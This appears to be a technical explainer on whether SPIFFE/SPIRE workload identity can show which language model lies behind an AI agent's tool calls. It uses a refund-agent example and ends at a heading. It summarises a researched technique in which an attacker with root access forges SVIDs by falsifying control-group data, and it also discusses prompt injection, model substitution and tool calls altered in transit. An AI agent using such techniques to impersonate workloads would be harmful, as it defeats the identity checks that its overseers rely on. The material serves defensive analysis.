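# Workload identity and model identity in AI agents: what SPIFFE attestation can show

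## SPIFFE identities, agent runtimes and the models they call

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for giving running programs identities that other software can check. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for open-source infrastructure software, hosts the project. A program requests an identity over a local interface, and the platform inspects it. If the program matches a description registered by an administrator, it receives a short-lived signed document containing its name. A payments service, for example, can then verify that a request came from the billing service and not from another program on the network.

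An AI agent is a program that calls a large language model in a loop and acts on the replies. Like any other program, it can hold a SPIFFE identity. People who rely on an agent often also want to know which model, and which version of it, proposed an action such as a refund or a database deletion. A SPIFFE identity identifies the program, but it is much less clear whether it can also show which model the program called, because the model usually runs somewhere else, often on another company's machines.

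### Signatures, hashes and certificates

In public-key cryptography, a signer holds two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone can have. The signer combines a message with the private key to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that what they say is true, so a signed document that names a model could still name the wrong one.

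A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Two parties can therefore check whether they have the same model file, even one of several hundred gigabytes, by comparing 64 hexadecimal characters. But they have to trust whoever computed the hashes, because a server could hash one file correctly and then load another.

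A certificate is a document, signed by a certificate authority, that ties a name to a public key. A receiver who already trusts that authority can accept the tie. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) describes such a credential as two parts: the signed document, which its holder shows to others, and the matching private key, which the holder uses only in a computation that proves possession of the key. A thief who copies the certificate cannot use it without the key. A bearer token lacks this protection, because anyone who holds the token can use it.

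### Why stored passwords and API keys lost ground

For a long time, programs authenticated as people did, with a secret given to them in advance, such as a password or an API key (a long random string that a service accepts as proof of who is calling). *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026) lists the problems with this. Somebody has to deliver each secret and replace it periodically, by hand or with purpose-built automation, and an attacker who steals one can impersonate the program.

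Secrets are easy to steal because developers leave them in code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. The company also retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. A key that nobody replaces can therefore remain useful to a thief for years. Agents have added to the leaks. Configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, exposed 24,008 unique secrets on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such leaks and so has an interest in large numbers, but the retest result is hard to dismiss.

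In the newer practice, the platform attests to the program's identity, so the program doesn't need one secret to fetch another. A program needs neither a password nor its own name to call SPIFFE's local interface, the Workload API. The implementation examines the calling process from outside. SPIRE, the reference implementation described in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, compares properties of the process, such as its user ID or Kubernetes service account, with those an administrator registered beforehand.

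The resulting credentials expire quickly and renew automatically, so a stolen one soon stops working. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho give an example token that lasts 300 seconds. But even a short-lived credential can become outdated before it expires. SPIFFE's core specification warns that an assertion may be true when the authority signs it and false by the time somebody relies on it, and advises operators to leave out volatile facts. It treats the region where a workload runs as fairly stable, and roles and group memberships as more likely to change. The name of the model behind an agent is surely volatile too, since a program can switch models between requests without restarting.

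### SPIFFE IDs, trust domains and SVIDs

A workload, in SPIFFE's vocabulary, is a piece of running software that does one job. It may be a single process, or a web server spread over many machines. Its name is a SPIFFE ID, a web-style address such as:

`spiffe://example.com/support/refund-agent`

The part after the double slash, `example.com`, names the trust domain, which is the set of systems that share one root of trust. A trust domain typically covers a company, a department or an environment such as production. All its workloads receive identity documents that can be verified against the same root keys. Operators choose their own trust domain names, and no registry prevents two of them from choosing the same one. If they do, neither can forge the other's identities, because each has its own keys and documents issued by one fail verification in the other's domain.

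The rest of the address is the path, and SPIFFE leaves its meaning to the administrator. An administrator could issue `spiffe://example.com/support/refund-agent/acme-large-2026-09-14`, which ends with the name of a model (Acme and its models are invented). The address and the signature over it would be valid even if nothing had checked that the agent calls that model.

A SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID) contains a SPIFFE ID, a signature from an authority in the trust domain and, optionally, the workload's public key. The two established forms are an X.509 certificate, the type that secures websites, and a JSON Web Token, a compact piece of signed text. SPIFFE recommends the certificate wherever possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can replay it. A newer form binds the token to a key, but its specification, SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID*, is still marked "Incubating", and implementations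 may omit the form.

SPIFFE's *X509-SVID* requires a certificate to hold exactly one SPIFFE ID, which is a URI. A receiver must reject a certificate that identifies its subject with more than one URI. The receiver follows the signatures up to an authority it trusts, then confirms that the certificate belongs to a workload rather than an authority and that the ID has a path. Validation does not check what the workload does or which other services it consults.

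Two workloads usually use these certificates in mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, only the server presents a certificate, and the client remains anonymous at that level. In mutual TLS, both ends present a certificate and prove they hold the matching private key. When an agent connects this way to a tool server, the service that receives a tool call and decides whether to act on it, the tool server learns the SPIFFE ID of whatever is at the other end of the connection, which may be a gateway. Salowey and colleagues point out that a gateway that ends one TLS connection and opens another breaks the link between the original caller and the workload behind the gateway, so that workload needs a further credential inside the request to identify the caller.

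### The agent loop

An agent consists of at least two pieces of software that are easy to confuse. The agent runtime manages the work. The inference server loads a model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and uses them to compute replies. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft, treats agents as workloads and describes the loop they run. The following steps summarize that loop, using the example of a customer who wants a refund.

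1. The customer, or another program, sends the runtime a request.
2. The runtime assembles the context and sends it to the model. The context may include the request, a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier calls.
3. The model returns text. The text may propose a tool call: use the refund tool, for this order, for this amount. So far no money has moved.
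4. The runtime reads the proposal, opens a connection to the tool server and makes the call.
5. The tool server returns a result. The runtime can add it to the context and go back to step 2, until the model or the runtime's own logic ends the task.
6. The runtime may then send the customer an answer.

In step 4, the runtime, not the model, holds the credential and opens the connection. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to credentials because an attacker could plant instructions in its input (a prompt injection) and get it to use or disclose them.

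The tool server authenticates the runtime, so it cannot tell from the connection which model the runtime is using. Suppose the operator replaces the model between two refund calls and changes nothing else that the platform checks. The runtime presents the same SVID and completes the same kind of handshake, and the tool server logs the same SPIFFE ID. The model supplies text to the runtime, and neither the SVID nor the handshake depends on where that text came from.

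In step 2, the runtime makes a separate connection to the inference server. If one organisation runs both, it can give the inference server its own SVID so that the runtime can check which workload is answering. With a commercial model service, the runtime normally receives a certificate for the provider's web address and sends an API key. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, states that SPIFFE and SPIRE depend on knowledge and control of the infrastructure on which a workload runs. This is an obstacle because a customer has neither for a provider's servers.

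### What "which model" can mean

Even with full access to every machine, somebody would have to decide what counts as the same model. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identity of a model (the trained weights, their architecture and their origin) from that of an agent (a configured deployment with its prompt and tools) and that of a workload (the running process). On this account, two deployments of the same weights are the same model, even if they behave differently. The paper also separates out delegated identity, the authority that a person or organisation gives an agent, which has no bearing on the weights.

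In practice, people use "the model" more loosely than that, and a claim that is precise under one meaning of the term can be uninformative under another.

| What the claim refers to | Illustration | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised name | "Acme Large" on a price list | Whatever the provider puts behind the name |
| Moving alias | `acme-large-latest` | The release to which the alias points this week |
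| Dated snapshot | `acme-large-2026-09-14` | Numerical precision and serving software, unless the provider fixes them too |
| Set of weights | A hash of the weight files | System prompt, sampling settings, serving software |
| Weights with precision, system prompt and sampling settings | Hashes of the files and of the configuration | Random choices during generation, small differences in hardware arithmetic |

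Precision is the number of bits that the server uses for each weight. A provider can store a model at 16 bits per weight and serve a copy reduced to 8 or 4, which takes less memory and may answer somewhat differently. The reduced copy has a different hash but may be sold under the same name. Sampling settings control how the server picks each next word from the probabilities that the model computes. With random sampling, the same weights can give different replies to the same prompt, so one odd answer is weak evidence that somebody has changed the model.

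How much of this matters depends on what the user needs to do. A bank that tested a dated snapshot before giving an agent access to customer accounts mostly wants to know that it is still getting that snapshot. An investigator who wants to reproduce a harmful tool call needs everything in the last row of the table, plus the context that the runtime sent. A model card, in which a developer describes a model's training data, intended use and test results, doesn't help either of them much. Otsuka and colleagues note that it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described.

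### Four questions about a tool call

When a tool call arrives with a valid SVID, there are four separate things to ask about where it came from:

1. Which software asked for the identity?
2. Which model was that software configured to use?
3. Which weights did the inference server load?
4. Which weights produced this call?

SPIFFE addresses the question about software. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content", and count both the weights and the system prompt as content.

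A configuration file can name the model an agent is set up to use, and an identity system could copy that name into a credential. South expects companies to do something like this, with fields such as `agent_model` and `agent_version` in an agent's identity token. A signature over such a field would show that the authority had asserted the name. But the runtime might still have sent its requests to an alias, or to an API router that forwards requests to one of several providers, and a different model might have processed them. Serving a model other than the one named is called model substitution, whether the cause is fraud, accident or an undisclosed routing rule.

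Knowing which weights a server loaded narrows the possibilities further, but one server can hold several sets and answer some requests with a set that costs less to run. The agent runtime can also alter the model's proposed call before making it, or make a call that no model proposed. To trace a call to particular weights, an investigator therefore needs evidence about the computation that produced the model's text and a link from that text to the request the tool server received.

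The evidence on these questions takes several forms. The SPIFFE specifications and SPIRE's code define what the platform checks before it issues an identity. Field studies of hosted services and routers compare the models customers ordered with the ones they seem to have received. In controlled experiments, researchers deliberately change a component or swap a model to test whether hashes, output checks or behavioural fingerprints (patterns in a model's outputs or actions) reveal it. Trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter, can sign a report of what a server loaded. Other researchers recompute a model's output or construct a mathematical proof of it. Several groups have also drafted credential formats that would carry such evidence along with the agent's identity.

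## The specifications and code: what SPIRE checks before it issues an identity

SPIRE consists of a central server, which holds the signing keys and a register of workloads, and a daemon called the SPIRE agent, which runs on every machine that hosts workloads and is unrelated to AI agents. The server first checks the machine, and the SPIRE agent on that machine then checks each program that requests an identity. Both checks are older than agents built on language models. What they can show about a model depends on which properties of a program they cover and when they run.

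### Checking the machine

When a SPIRE agent first connects to the server, it has to prove which machine it is running on. This step is called node attestation. SPIFFE illustrates it with a virtual machine rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS):

1. The SPIRE agent obtains an identity document for the machine from AWS.
2. It sends the document to the server over an encrypted connection. To confirm that it has reached the right server, it uses root certificates that the operator supplied beforehand.
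3. The server calls AWS, which confirms that the document is valid.
4. The server can request more facts about the machine from AWS, such as its tags, and stores them as node selectors.
5. The server issues an SVID to the SPIRE agent itself.

Other machines use other proofs, some much stronger than others. A private key inside a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip attached to the machine, is hard to move to another machine. A join token is a single-use secret that the server generates and an operator passes to the SPIRE agent. It shows only that whoever started the agent had the token.

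None of these proofs alone shows that the software on the machine is intact. In *Federating Trust Perimeters*, Segat (2026) mentions an experimental plugin that adds this check. With the plugin, SPIRE issues identities on a machine only if the machine passes checks by Keylime, a tool that uses the TPM to test boot and runtime integrity.

### Registration entries

SPIRE stores the administrator's description of each workload as a registration entry. According to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, an entry contains a SPIFFE ID, one or more selectors that the workload must have, and a parent ID. The parent ID names the SPIRE agent or group of machines where the workload may run. The server sends each SPIRE agent only the entries for its own machine, so a machine that hosts customer-support agents does not have to receive the payroll system's identities.

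For X.509 certificates, the SPIRE agent generates a key pair for each entry, has the server sign a certificate, and caches the result without waiting for a workload to appear. The server therefore signs the certificate before anything has inspected the process that will use it. Workload attestation later checks the process, but only to determine whether it may collect the certificate. Nothing the agent learns about a running process goes into the certificate.

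### From the socket to the SVID

A workload calls the Workload API over a Unix domain socket, a connection point that looks like a file and that only programs on the same machine can reach. Segat describes the interface as unauthenticated by design, which sounds alarming, but the SPIRE agent establishes who is calling by other means:

1. The workload connects to the socket.
2. The SPIRE agent obtains the caller's process ID, the number that the operating system gives each running program, from the kernel. The workload does not supply this number, so it cannot simply claim someone else's.
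3. The SPIRE agent passes the process ID to its attestor plugins.
4. Each plugin looks up the process in one part of the platform and returns what it finds as selectors.
5. The SPIRE agent pools the selectors and compares them with the cached registration entries.
6. If an entry matches, the SPIRE agent delivers the SVID. For X.509, the workload receives the certificate, its private key and the root certificates it needs to check other workloads.

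SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists five built-in workload attestors: Unix, Docker, Kubernetes, systemd (the Linux service manager) and Slurm (a job scheduler for computing clusters). The Unix attestor reads facts about the process from the kernel. The Docker attestor queries the Docker daemon about the container and the image it started from, according to the SPIRE code documentation on pkg.go.dev.

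The Kubernetes plugin takes more steps. Kubernetes runs containers across many machines and groups the containers into pods. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced what the plugin does. The plugin first reads the process's control group, a Linux grouping of processes whose path contains the pod and container IDs. It then fetches a list of pods from the kubelet, the Kubernetes daemon on the machine, finds the pod with those IDs, and copies the selectors from that pod's description.

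A plugin returns no selectors for a process it does not cover, such as a program running outside Kubernetes in the case of the Kubernetes plugin. If the plugin does cover the process but cannot gather every selector, the interface described on pkg.go.dev requires the call to fail rather than return a partial list.

The receiver of an SVID sees almost nothing of what SPIRE checked. Unit 42 printed a token that SPIRE had issued in its test cluster. The token's decoded body contains an intended audience, a SPIFFE ID, and issue and expiry times 300 seconds apart. It contains no selectors, so it gives a tool server the workload's name but not the properties the SPIRE agent checked. The name doesn't identify those properties either, because several registration entries may specify the same SPIFFE ID. One entry could require an exact container image and another only a user ID. The token would not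 show which one had matched, so the tool server's operator would have to read the entries.

### Hashes of software and labels from the platform

SPIRE can collect dozens of selectors, which fall into two groups that support very different conclusions. Some contain a hash of software. The others are labels that an administrator or the platform has attached to the workload, and they stay the same if somebody replaces the software.

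| Selector | What it records | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| `unix:uid`, `unix:gid` | User and group numbers of the process | Label |
| `unix:path` | Location of the executable file | Label |
| `unix:sha256` | SHA-256 of the executable file | Hash |
| `docker:label` | A text label on the container | Label |
| `docker:image_id` | An identifier for the container's image | Meant to be a hash |
| `k8s:ns`, `k8s:sa` | The pod's namespace and service account | Label |
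| `k8s:pod-label` | A text label on the pod | Label |
| `k8s:container-image`, with a tag | The image's name and version tag | Label |
| `k8s:container-image`, with a digest | The image's SHA-256 digest | Hash |

A container image is the packaged set of files a container starts from. A namespace is a named section of a Kubernetes cluster, and a service account is an account for programs rather than people.

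It is somewhat unclear what value the Docker image selector takes. When a contributor proposed documentation that gave the value as a repository name and tag (Souto, in *Update plugin_agent_workloadattestor_docker.md*), a reviewer objected that it should be a truncated SHA-256 of the image's configuration. Souto answered that the text came from experience of running SPIRE. An operator who wants to pin a Docker image should probably check the value SPIRE returns before relying on it.

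The difference between a tag and a digest matters because a developer can move a tag such as `refund-agent:stable` to a new image at any time. Kubernetes ignores the tag when an image reference also includes a digest. With a tag alone, Kubernetes usually defaults to skipping the download if the machine already has an image under that name, so two machines can run different images under the same tag.

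In Unit 42's test cluster, the Kubernetes plugin returned 16 selectors for a single process, and only two of them contained an image digest (the same digest, once for the pod and once for the container). The pod selector is looser, because an entry that requires it would also accept a request from a helper container in the same pod. SPIRE has an option, documented on pkg.go.dev, that turns off container selectors and leaves only the pod selectors.

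Labels can contain any text, so a team could add `model: acme-large` to a pod. That label becomes a selector, which a registration entry can require. SPIRL, a commercial SPIFFE implementation, can also turn chosen environment variables into attributes, according to SPIRL's *Docker Workload Attestor*. Developers often use such a variable to tell an agent which model to call. Either method would only copy a name from the deployment's configuration, without contacting the inference server.

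### When an entry matches

An entry matches a workload if the plugins found every selector in the entry on that workload. Any other selectors they found don't affect the match.

Suppose the refund agent runs in the namespace `support` under the service account `refund`, and its administrator has registered two entries. Entry A requires that namespace and service account. Entry B also requires the digest of the current image, which starts with `1f3a`. The team then releases a new image, whose digest starts with `9c07`.

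| | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE ID | `spiffe://example.com/support/refund-agent` | `spiffe://example.com/support/refund-agent/release-41` |
| `k8s:ns:support` | Required | Required |
| `k8s:sa:refund` | Required | Required |
| `k8s:container-image:…@sha256:1f3a…` | Not required | Required |
| Old image | Matches | Matches |
| New image | Matches | Does not match |

With the old image, both entries match and the workload is entitled to both SVIDs, but with the new image it can obtain only the SVID for entry A. A tool server that accepts only the `release-41` name would now refuse the agent until the administrator registered the new release, while one that accepts entry A's name would still accept it.

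If the administrator had given both entries the same SPIFFE ID, entry B would be pointless, because any workload that failed entry B's image check could get that ID through entry A. The rule also cannot exclude anything, so an administrator who wants to allow "any image except the one with the bug" has to list the acceptable images, one entry for each.

Tutorials use entries like A. SPIFFE's examples select on a namespace or a Unix group number, and Unit 42's test entries select on a namespace and a service account. These entries are easier to maintain because a team's namespace may not change for years. The team may release a new image several times a day, so entry B needs a release process that updates the registration automatically. In a deployment that follows the examples, a valid SVID is evidence about where a program runs and under which account, but it provides very little evidence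 about the code.

### Is the workload "measured at runtime"?

Writers often credit SPIFFE with more than this. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (Avirneni, 2025) says that attestation ties identities to "real, verifiable conditions at runtime", and lists image hashes alongside service accounts as examples. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) describes workloads as continuously verified for integrity. In computer security, measuring software means hashing it with a component that the software cannot alter. Whether SPIRE does something like this depends on its configuration.

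The Unix plugin doesn't hash a workload's executable by default. According to SPIFFE's *Agent plugin*, `unix:sha256` is available only if the operator turns on an option for finding the workload's path. The SPIRE agent then follows the link at `/proc/<pid>/exe`, where Linux records which executable a process is running, and hashes that file. The agent will probably need to run as root or as the same user as the workload to read the link. The operator can also set a size limit or disable hashing, since a hostile program could keep the SPIRE agent busy with very large executables.

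Now suppose the refund agent is a Python script, `refund_agent.py`. The kernel executes the Python interpreter, which reads the script as data, so `/proc/<pid>/exe` points to the interpreter and `unix:sha256` is the interpreter's hash. Somebody could rewrite every line of the agent without changing this hash, and every other script that runs under the same interpreter shares it. A routine security update to Python would change the hash even if the agent stayed the same.

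JavaScript agents have the same problem with their interpreter. For an agent written in a compiled language such as Go or Rust, the hash covers the agent's code but not what the program reads after it starts, which may include the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the setting that names the model.

An image digest covers much more, because the script, the interpreter and the libraries all normally ship inside the image. The SPIRE agent copies this digest from the kubelet's description of the pod, which records the image that the container started from. Nothing in the process rehashes the files in the running container, so the digest does not reflect files mounted from elsewhere, or files downloaded or changed after startup. Teams that host their own models often keep the weights outside the image because of their size, and a model on another company's servers is not in the image either.

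SPIRE accepts custom attestor plugins, and SPIRL's *Workload Attestation Methods* describes an option to hand the check to an external service. A plugin on an inference server could therefore hash the weight files on disk and return the hash as a selector. This would be evidence about the files, but not about what the server had already loaded into memory, and the machine's operator could still falsify the hash.

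### Renewal without another inspection

An SVID lasts for one hour by default, according to Vega, and the SPIRE agent normally replaces an X.509 SVID halfway through its life. This replacement apparently does not involve a new check of the workload.

A workload receives its certificates and their replacements over one long-lived connection. The code documentation on pkg.go.dev shows that SPIRE subscribes the workload to cache changes under a fixed set of selectors. The configuration reference states that rate limits apply after attestation, and that SPIRE enforces them when a connection opens, not for each message. Together, these details imply that the SPIRE agent collects the selectors once, when the workload connects, and uses them for every renewal. If so, a process that stayed connected for 30 days would receive about 1,440 certificates based on a single inspection.

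If a team deploys a new image, Kubernetes starts a new container, whose process opens a new connection, and the SPIRE agent checks that process. But if somebody edits a prompt file that the existing process rereads, the process doesn't open a new connection, so the agent doesn't check it again. Tokens work differently, because a workload makes a separate call to fetch each one and the agent attests the caller every time. These checks cover the same properties as the first, though, so they would also miss the edited prompt.

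Changes to the registration entries spread faster. Each SPIRE agent synchronises with the server every five seconds by default, so an administrator can stop renewals almost at once by deleting an entry. A certificate the workload already holds will still pass cryptographic checks until it expires, which may take a while in some deployments. An operator who wants workloads to survive a long outage can set an availability target of at least 24 hours. SPIRE applies the target only if certificate lifetimes exceed it by at least 12 hours, so those certificates are valid for 36 hours or more.

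"Inspected on connection" would be a fairer description than "measured at runtime", and "continuously verified" is hard to square with the documentation at all.

### What a signature on the image adds

Pinning an image's digest gives strong evidence about the image, but the digest must be updated with every release. Operators can instead accept any image signed by a trusted party. Several SPIFFE implementations support this through Sigstore, an open-source system for signing software. SPIRL's *Kubernetes Workload Attestor* describes one version in detail.

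SPIRL's agent looks up the signatures for the workload's image and checks them against a list of permitted signers. If one is valid, the agent adds attributes to the workload, including the signer's identity (for example, a particular release workflow on GitHub), the identity provider that vouched for the signer, and the signature's position in Rekor, a transparency log. By default, SPIRL also requires a provenance attestation, a separate signed statement of the source commit, workflow and build machine that produced the image.

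In the refund example, a policy could require the support team's release workflow to sign the image. The agent would then keep its identity through ordinary releases but lose it if somebody pushed an image built on a laptop.

If verification fails because the image has no signature, or because Rekor is unreachable, attestation still succeeds and SPIRL leaves out the signature attributes. SPIRL chose this so that a Rekor outage would not stop every workload from getting credentials, which seems reasonable. But an administrator who enables signature checks and forgets to require the attributes in the policy gets no protection from them. A careless wildcard that accepts any signer from GitHub's workflow system would also admit images signed by any organisation on GitHub. SPIRL caches successful checks for five minutes, so it may continue to accept a signer for that long after the administrator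 removes them.

Teleport, another SPIFFE implementation, makes the decision in its central authentication service instead of on the machine where the workload runs. In Teleport's *Sigstore Workload Attestation*, a local program finds the digest of the running image, fetches the signatures for it and sends them to the central service, which applies the policy. The central service still depends on the local program for the digest.

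A valid signature shows who approved an image and, with provenance, how it was built. If the image contains model weights, this would also be useful evidence about the model. If the agent calls a model over the network, the signature covers the code that makes the call and any model name the developers built into the image.

### Root access and delegated requests

All these checks rely on correct information from the operating system and the kubelet. In 2026, Unit 42 researchers registered a test workload and requested its identity from a process outside the workload's container, and SPIRE denied the request. They then acted as an attacker with root access (full administrative control of the machine) and falsified the control-group information that links a process to its container. When they repeated the request, the SPIRE agent issued a valid SVID in the test workload's name.

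Unit 42 also built a tool, Spooffe, that repeats the technique for every workload on a machine so defenders can see which identities an intruder would obtain. Unit 42 had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

The researchers exploited SPIRE's assumption that the node is trustworthy, which Unit 42 considers common to every machine-identity system. They did not break SPIRE's cryptography. The attacker needs root on the machine itself, and root inside an ordinary container is not enough. The technique gives the attacker the identities of workloads on that machine. Each SPIRE agent receives only the entries for its own machine, so careful use of parent IDs limits the damage.

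Unit 42 recommends hardening nodes, restricting root access, prohibiting privileged containers and host access, and relying less on weak selectors. It also advises treating every identity assigned to a compromised node as compromised.

The advice about selectors probably helps least against this technique. The Kubernetes plugin takes all its selectors from the kubelet's record of the pod, so an attacker who impersonates the pod should inherit its image digest along with its namespace. Adding `unix:sha256` would check a hash of the executable the attacker is actually running, but someone with root can run the same executable as the real workload. Keeping attackers from getting root is the more promising defence, especially for agents that execute shell commands or model-written code, because a prompt injection could let an attacker reach the host machine through a privileged container.

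Some configurations deliberately give a program similar powers. SPIRE's Delegated Identity API lets an approved program collect SVIDs on behalf of workloads that the SPIRE agent cannot attest directly. In one mode, the delegate supplies the selectors itself and the SPIRE agent performs no further check. According to the documentation, such a delegate can impersonate any workload whose SVIDs it obtains. The newer, still experimental Broker API is stricter because the delegate may only point to a workload, and the SPIRE agent collects the selectors.

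Teleport has a comparable weak point. Its *Workload Identity API & Workload Attestation* warns that, if an operator gets one sensitive setting wrong, an attacker could supply false information about processes and obtain SVIDs for unauthorised workloads.

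## One tool call traced through three deployments

An online shop runs an agent that handles refunds. A tool server that can pay customers back receives the request `POST /refunds?order=8812`, with the body `{"amount": 40, "currency": "EUR"}`. The caller has authenticated as `spiffe://shop.example/agent/refunds`, and the tool server's policy lets that caller refund up to €500 at a time. The shop could have built the agent in at least three ways:

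- In deployment A, the agent runtime and the model's weights share one container image. This suits a small model that the shop has trained for the job.
- In deployment B, the runtime calls an inference server that the shop runs itself. The inference server has its own SVID and reads its weights from a mounted volume, a disk that the platform attaches to the container.
- In deployment C, the runtime calls the API of Acme, an outside provider.

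The tool server receives the same request in all three.

### Six changes and the SVID

Whether a change affects an SVID depends on the selectors in the workload's registration entry. Suppose the shop runs SPIRE on Kubernetes, and the runtime's entry requires a namespace (`k8s:ns:shop`), a service account (`k8s:sa:refunds`) and the digest of the runtime's image (`k8s:container-image:…@sha256:…`). The inference server in deployment B has a similar entry, with its own service account, image digest and SPIFFE ID (`spiffe://shop.example/inference/main`). An environment variable outside the image sets which model the runtime uses. Neither ID has another entry with looser selectors.

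| Change | A: runtime | B: runtime | B: inference server | C: runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New runtime code, in a new image | Refused | Refused | Same | Refused |
| New model name in configuration | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Swapped weights | Refused | Same | Same | Same |
| Alias moved to a new snapshot | No alias | Same | Same | Same |
| Router serves another model | No router | Same | Changes | Same |
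| Tool call altered on its way back | Same | Same | Same | Same |

"Refused" means the changed workload gets no SVID until somebody registers its new digest. "Same" means the SPIFFE ID does not change, and "changes" means the workload presents a different SPIFFE ID to the other end of the connection.

If the entries required only the namespace and service account, as in most tutorials, every "refused" would become "same". If the shop registered each release under its own SPIFFE ID, the tool server could see that a different release was calling, but not how it differed.

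A change to the runtime code shows up most clearly, because the new image's digest matches no registration entry. Once the release pipeline registers that digest, the tool server receives the same ID as before.

Changing the model name in the environment variable has no effect on the SVID, even though Kubernetes replaces the pod. The SPIRE agent inspects the new process and finds the same three selectors. If the developers had written the name into a file inside the image, changing it would have changed the digest, but so would any other edit to the image, such as correcting a typo in a log message.

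Deployment A's one real advantage is that it can help trace swapped weights, because the weights are in the image and the digest covers them. The tool server never receives the digest, but an investigator could use the time of the refund to find the entry registered then, and from that the image and its weights. This works only if the shop had a single digest registered for the ID at the time. During a gradual release, the old and new images usually run side by side, and either could have sent the request. It also assumes that nobody overwrote the weights in a running container, since SPIRE doesn't rehash the files.

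In deployment B, an engineer can copy different weights onto the volume, restart the inference server and get the same two SVIDs as before. In deployment C, the weights are on Acme's machines, which the shop's SPIRE agents cannot reach.

A model change behind an alias is harder to notice than any change the shop makes itself. The runtime in deployment C requests `acme-large-latest`. When Acme points that name at a new snapshot, nothing at the shop restarts, and the runtime keeps requesting the same name. Deployment B can have the same problem on a smaller scale if the inference server loads whatever a link named `latest` on the volume points to.

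An API router adds another company to deployment C. The runtime checks the router's certificate, which identifies the router and not the provider behind it, and the router may pass the request to a model other than the one named, as researchers have observed in hosted services. In deployment B, an in-house router would end the runtime's TLS connection and present its own SVID in place of the inference server's. Whether the runtime rejects the router depends on how strictly it checks that SVID. *Workload Authentication Using Mutual TLS* (Salowey and Rosomakho, 2026) requires a client to verify at least the server's trust domain, and usually prefers a check of the whole identifier. A client that connects by hostname must also find that hostname in the certificate. A runtime that checked only the trust domain would accept any server in `shop.example`, including a test server running an experimental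 model. Configuring the runtime to accept only `spiffe://shop.example/inference/main` is probably the easiest protection against substitution in deployment B, although it does not check the weights on the volume.

For the last change, suppose the model proposes a refund of €40 and something turns the figure into €400 before the runtime reads it. In deployment A, the text never leaves the container, so changing it would require hostile code inside the container. In deployment B, TLS protects the text on a direct connection but not from a router that decrypts it. In deployment C, any router has the reply in readable form. After the change, the runtime authenticates correctly and requests a €400 refund, which is within its limit.

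### Tying the request to a key

The tool server also needs to verify that the holder of the SVID's private key sent this particular request. WIMSE, the workload identity working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, is drafting three ways to do this.

The first deployment uses mutual TLS. During the handshake, the runtime uses its private key to sign a record of the handshake messages. Both ends then derive shared session keys, which protect everything that follows. The tool server reads the SPIFFE ID from the certificate, compares it with a list of permitted callers and can write it to a log. But the private key never signs the refund request itself, so once the connection closes, the tool server has a log entry but no signature it could show an outsider. If the tool server is behind a gateway, the request also needs its own proof, as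 Salowey and Rosomakho recommend.

Both proofs of this kind start from a Workload Identity Token, a signed token that contains the workload's name and public key. SPIFFE's version is the WIT-SVID. The runtime sends this token with the request and includes evidence that it holds the matching private key.

Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token*, define that evidence as a second small token, which the runtime signs for each request. For the refund it would contain:

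- the address of the intended recipient, normally without the query part
- an expiry time, seconds or minutes ahead
- a unique ID
- a hash of the identity token
- hashes of certain other tokens in the request, such as one that identifies the customer

The tool server checks the signature with the public key from the identity token, recomputes the hashes, and compares the address and expiry time with what it expects. None of these checks depends on the request body. A gateway could therefore change 40 to 400, or the order number in the query, and the proof token would still pass. According to the draft, the token "does not protect major portions of the request and response".

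HTTP message signatures cover more. In *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026), the runtime signs the method, path, query, identity token and a hash of the body. It also signs the intended recipient's name, creation and expiry times, and a random number called a nonce. The signature leaves out the hostname because proxies often rewrite it. If a gateway changes the amount or the order number, verification fails.

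| | Mutual TLS | Proof token | HTTP message signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the runtime's key signs | The handshake | Recipient, expiry, unique ID, hashes of tokens | Method, path, query, body hash, identity token, recipient, times, nonce |
| Can the tool server identify a runtime behind a gateway? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would it notice if the gateway changed the amount? | No | No | Yes |

Replay remains possible with either proof. Both drafts advise recipients to reject a unique ID or nonce they have already received, but neither requires the machines in a cluster to share their records of these values. An intermediary that captured the refund request could send it to a second machine before it expired, and the customer would get €80 unless the tool server separately refused a second refund on the same order.

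HTTP signatures can also protect the model's reply. In deployment B, the runtime can set a flag that requires the inference server to sign its response. The signed response must include the nonce from the runtime's request, so an intermediary cannot substitute the answer to another prompt, and changing €40 to €400 would invalidate the signature. Of the three mechanisms, only this one would catch the altered tool call when a router sits between the runtime and the inference server.

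But Salowey and Sheffer note that signing may be impractical for streamed responses, and inference servers commonly stream their output a few words at a time. If the client has set the flag, a server that cannot sign must return an error. If the client has not set it, an intermediary can strip the signature and the runtime has to accept the unsigned reply. In deployment C, Acme would have to adopt the scheme first.

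### What the IETF's agent draft requires

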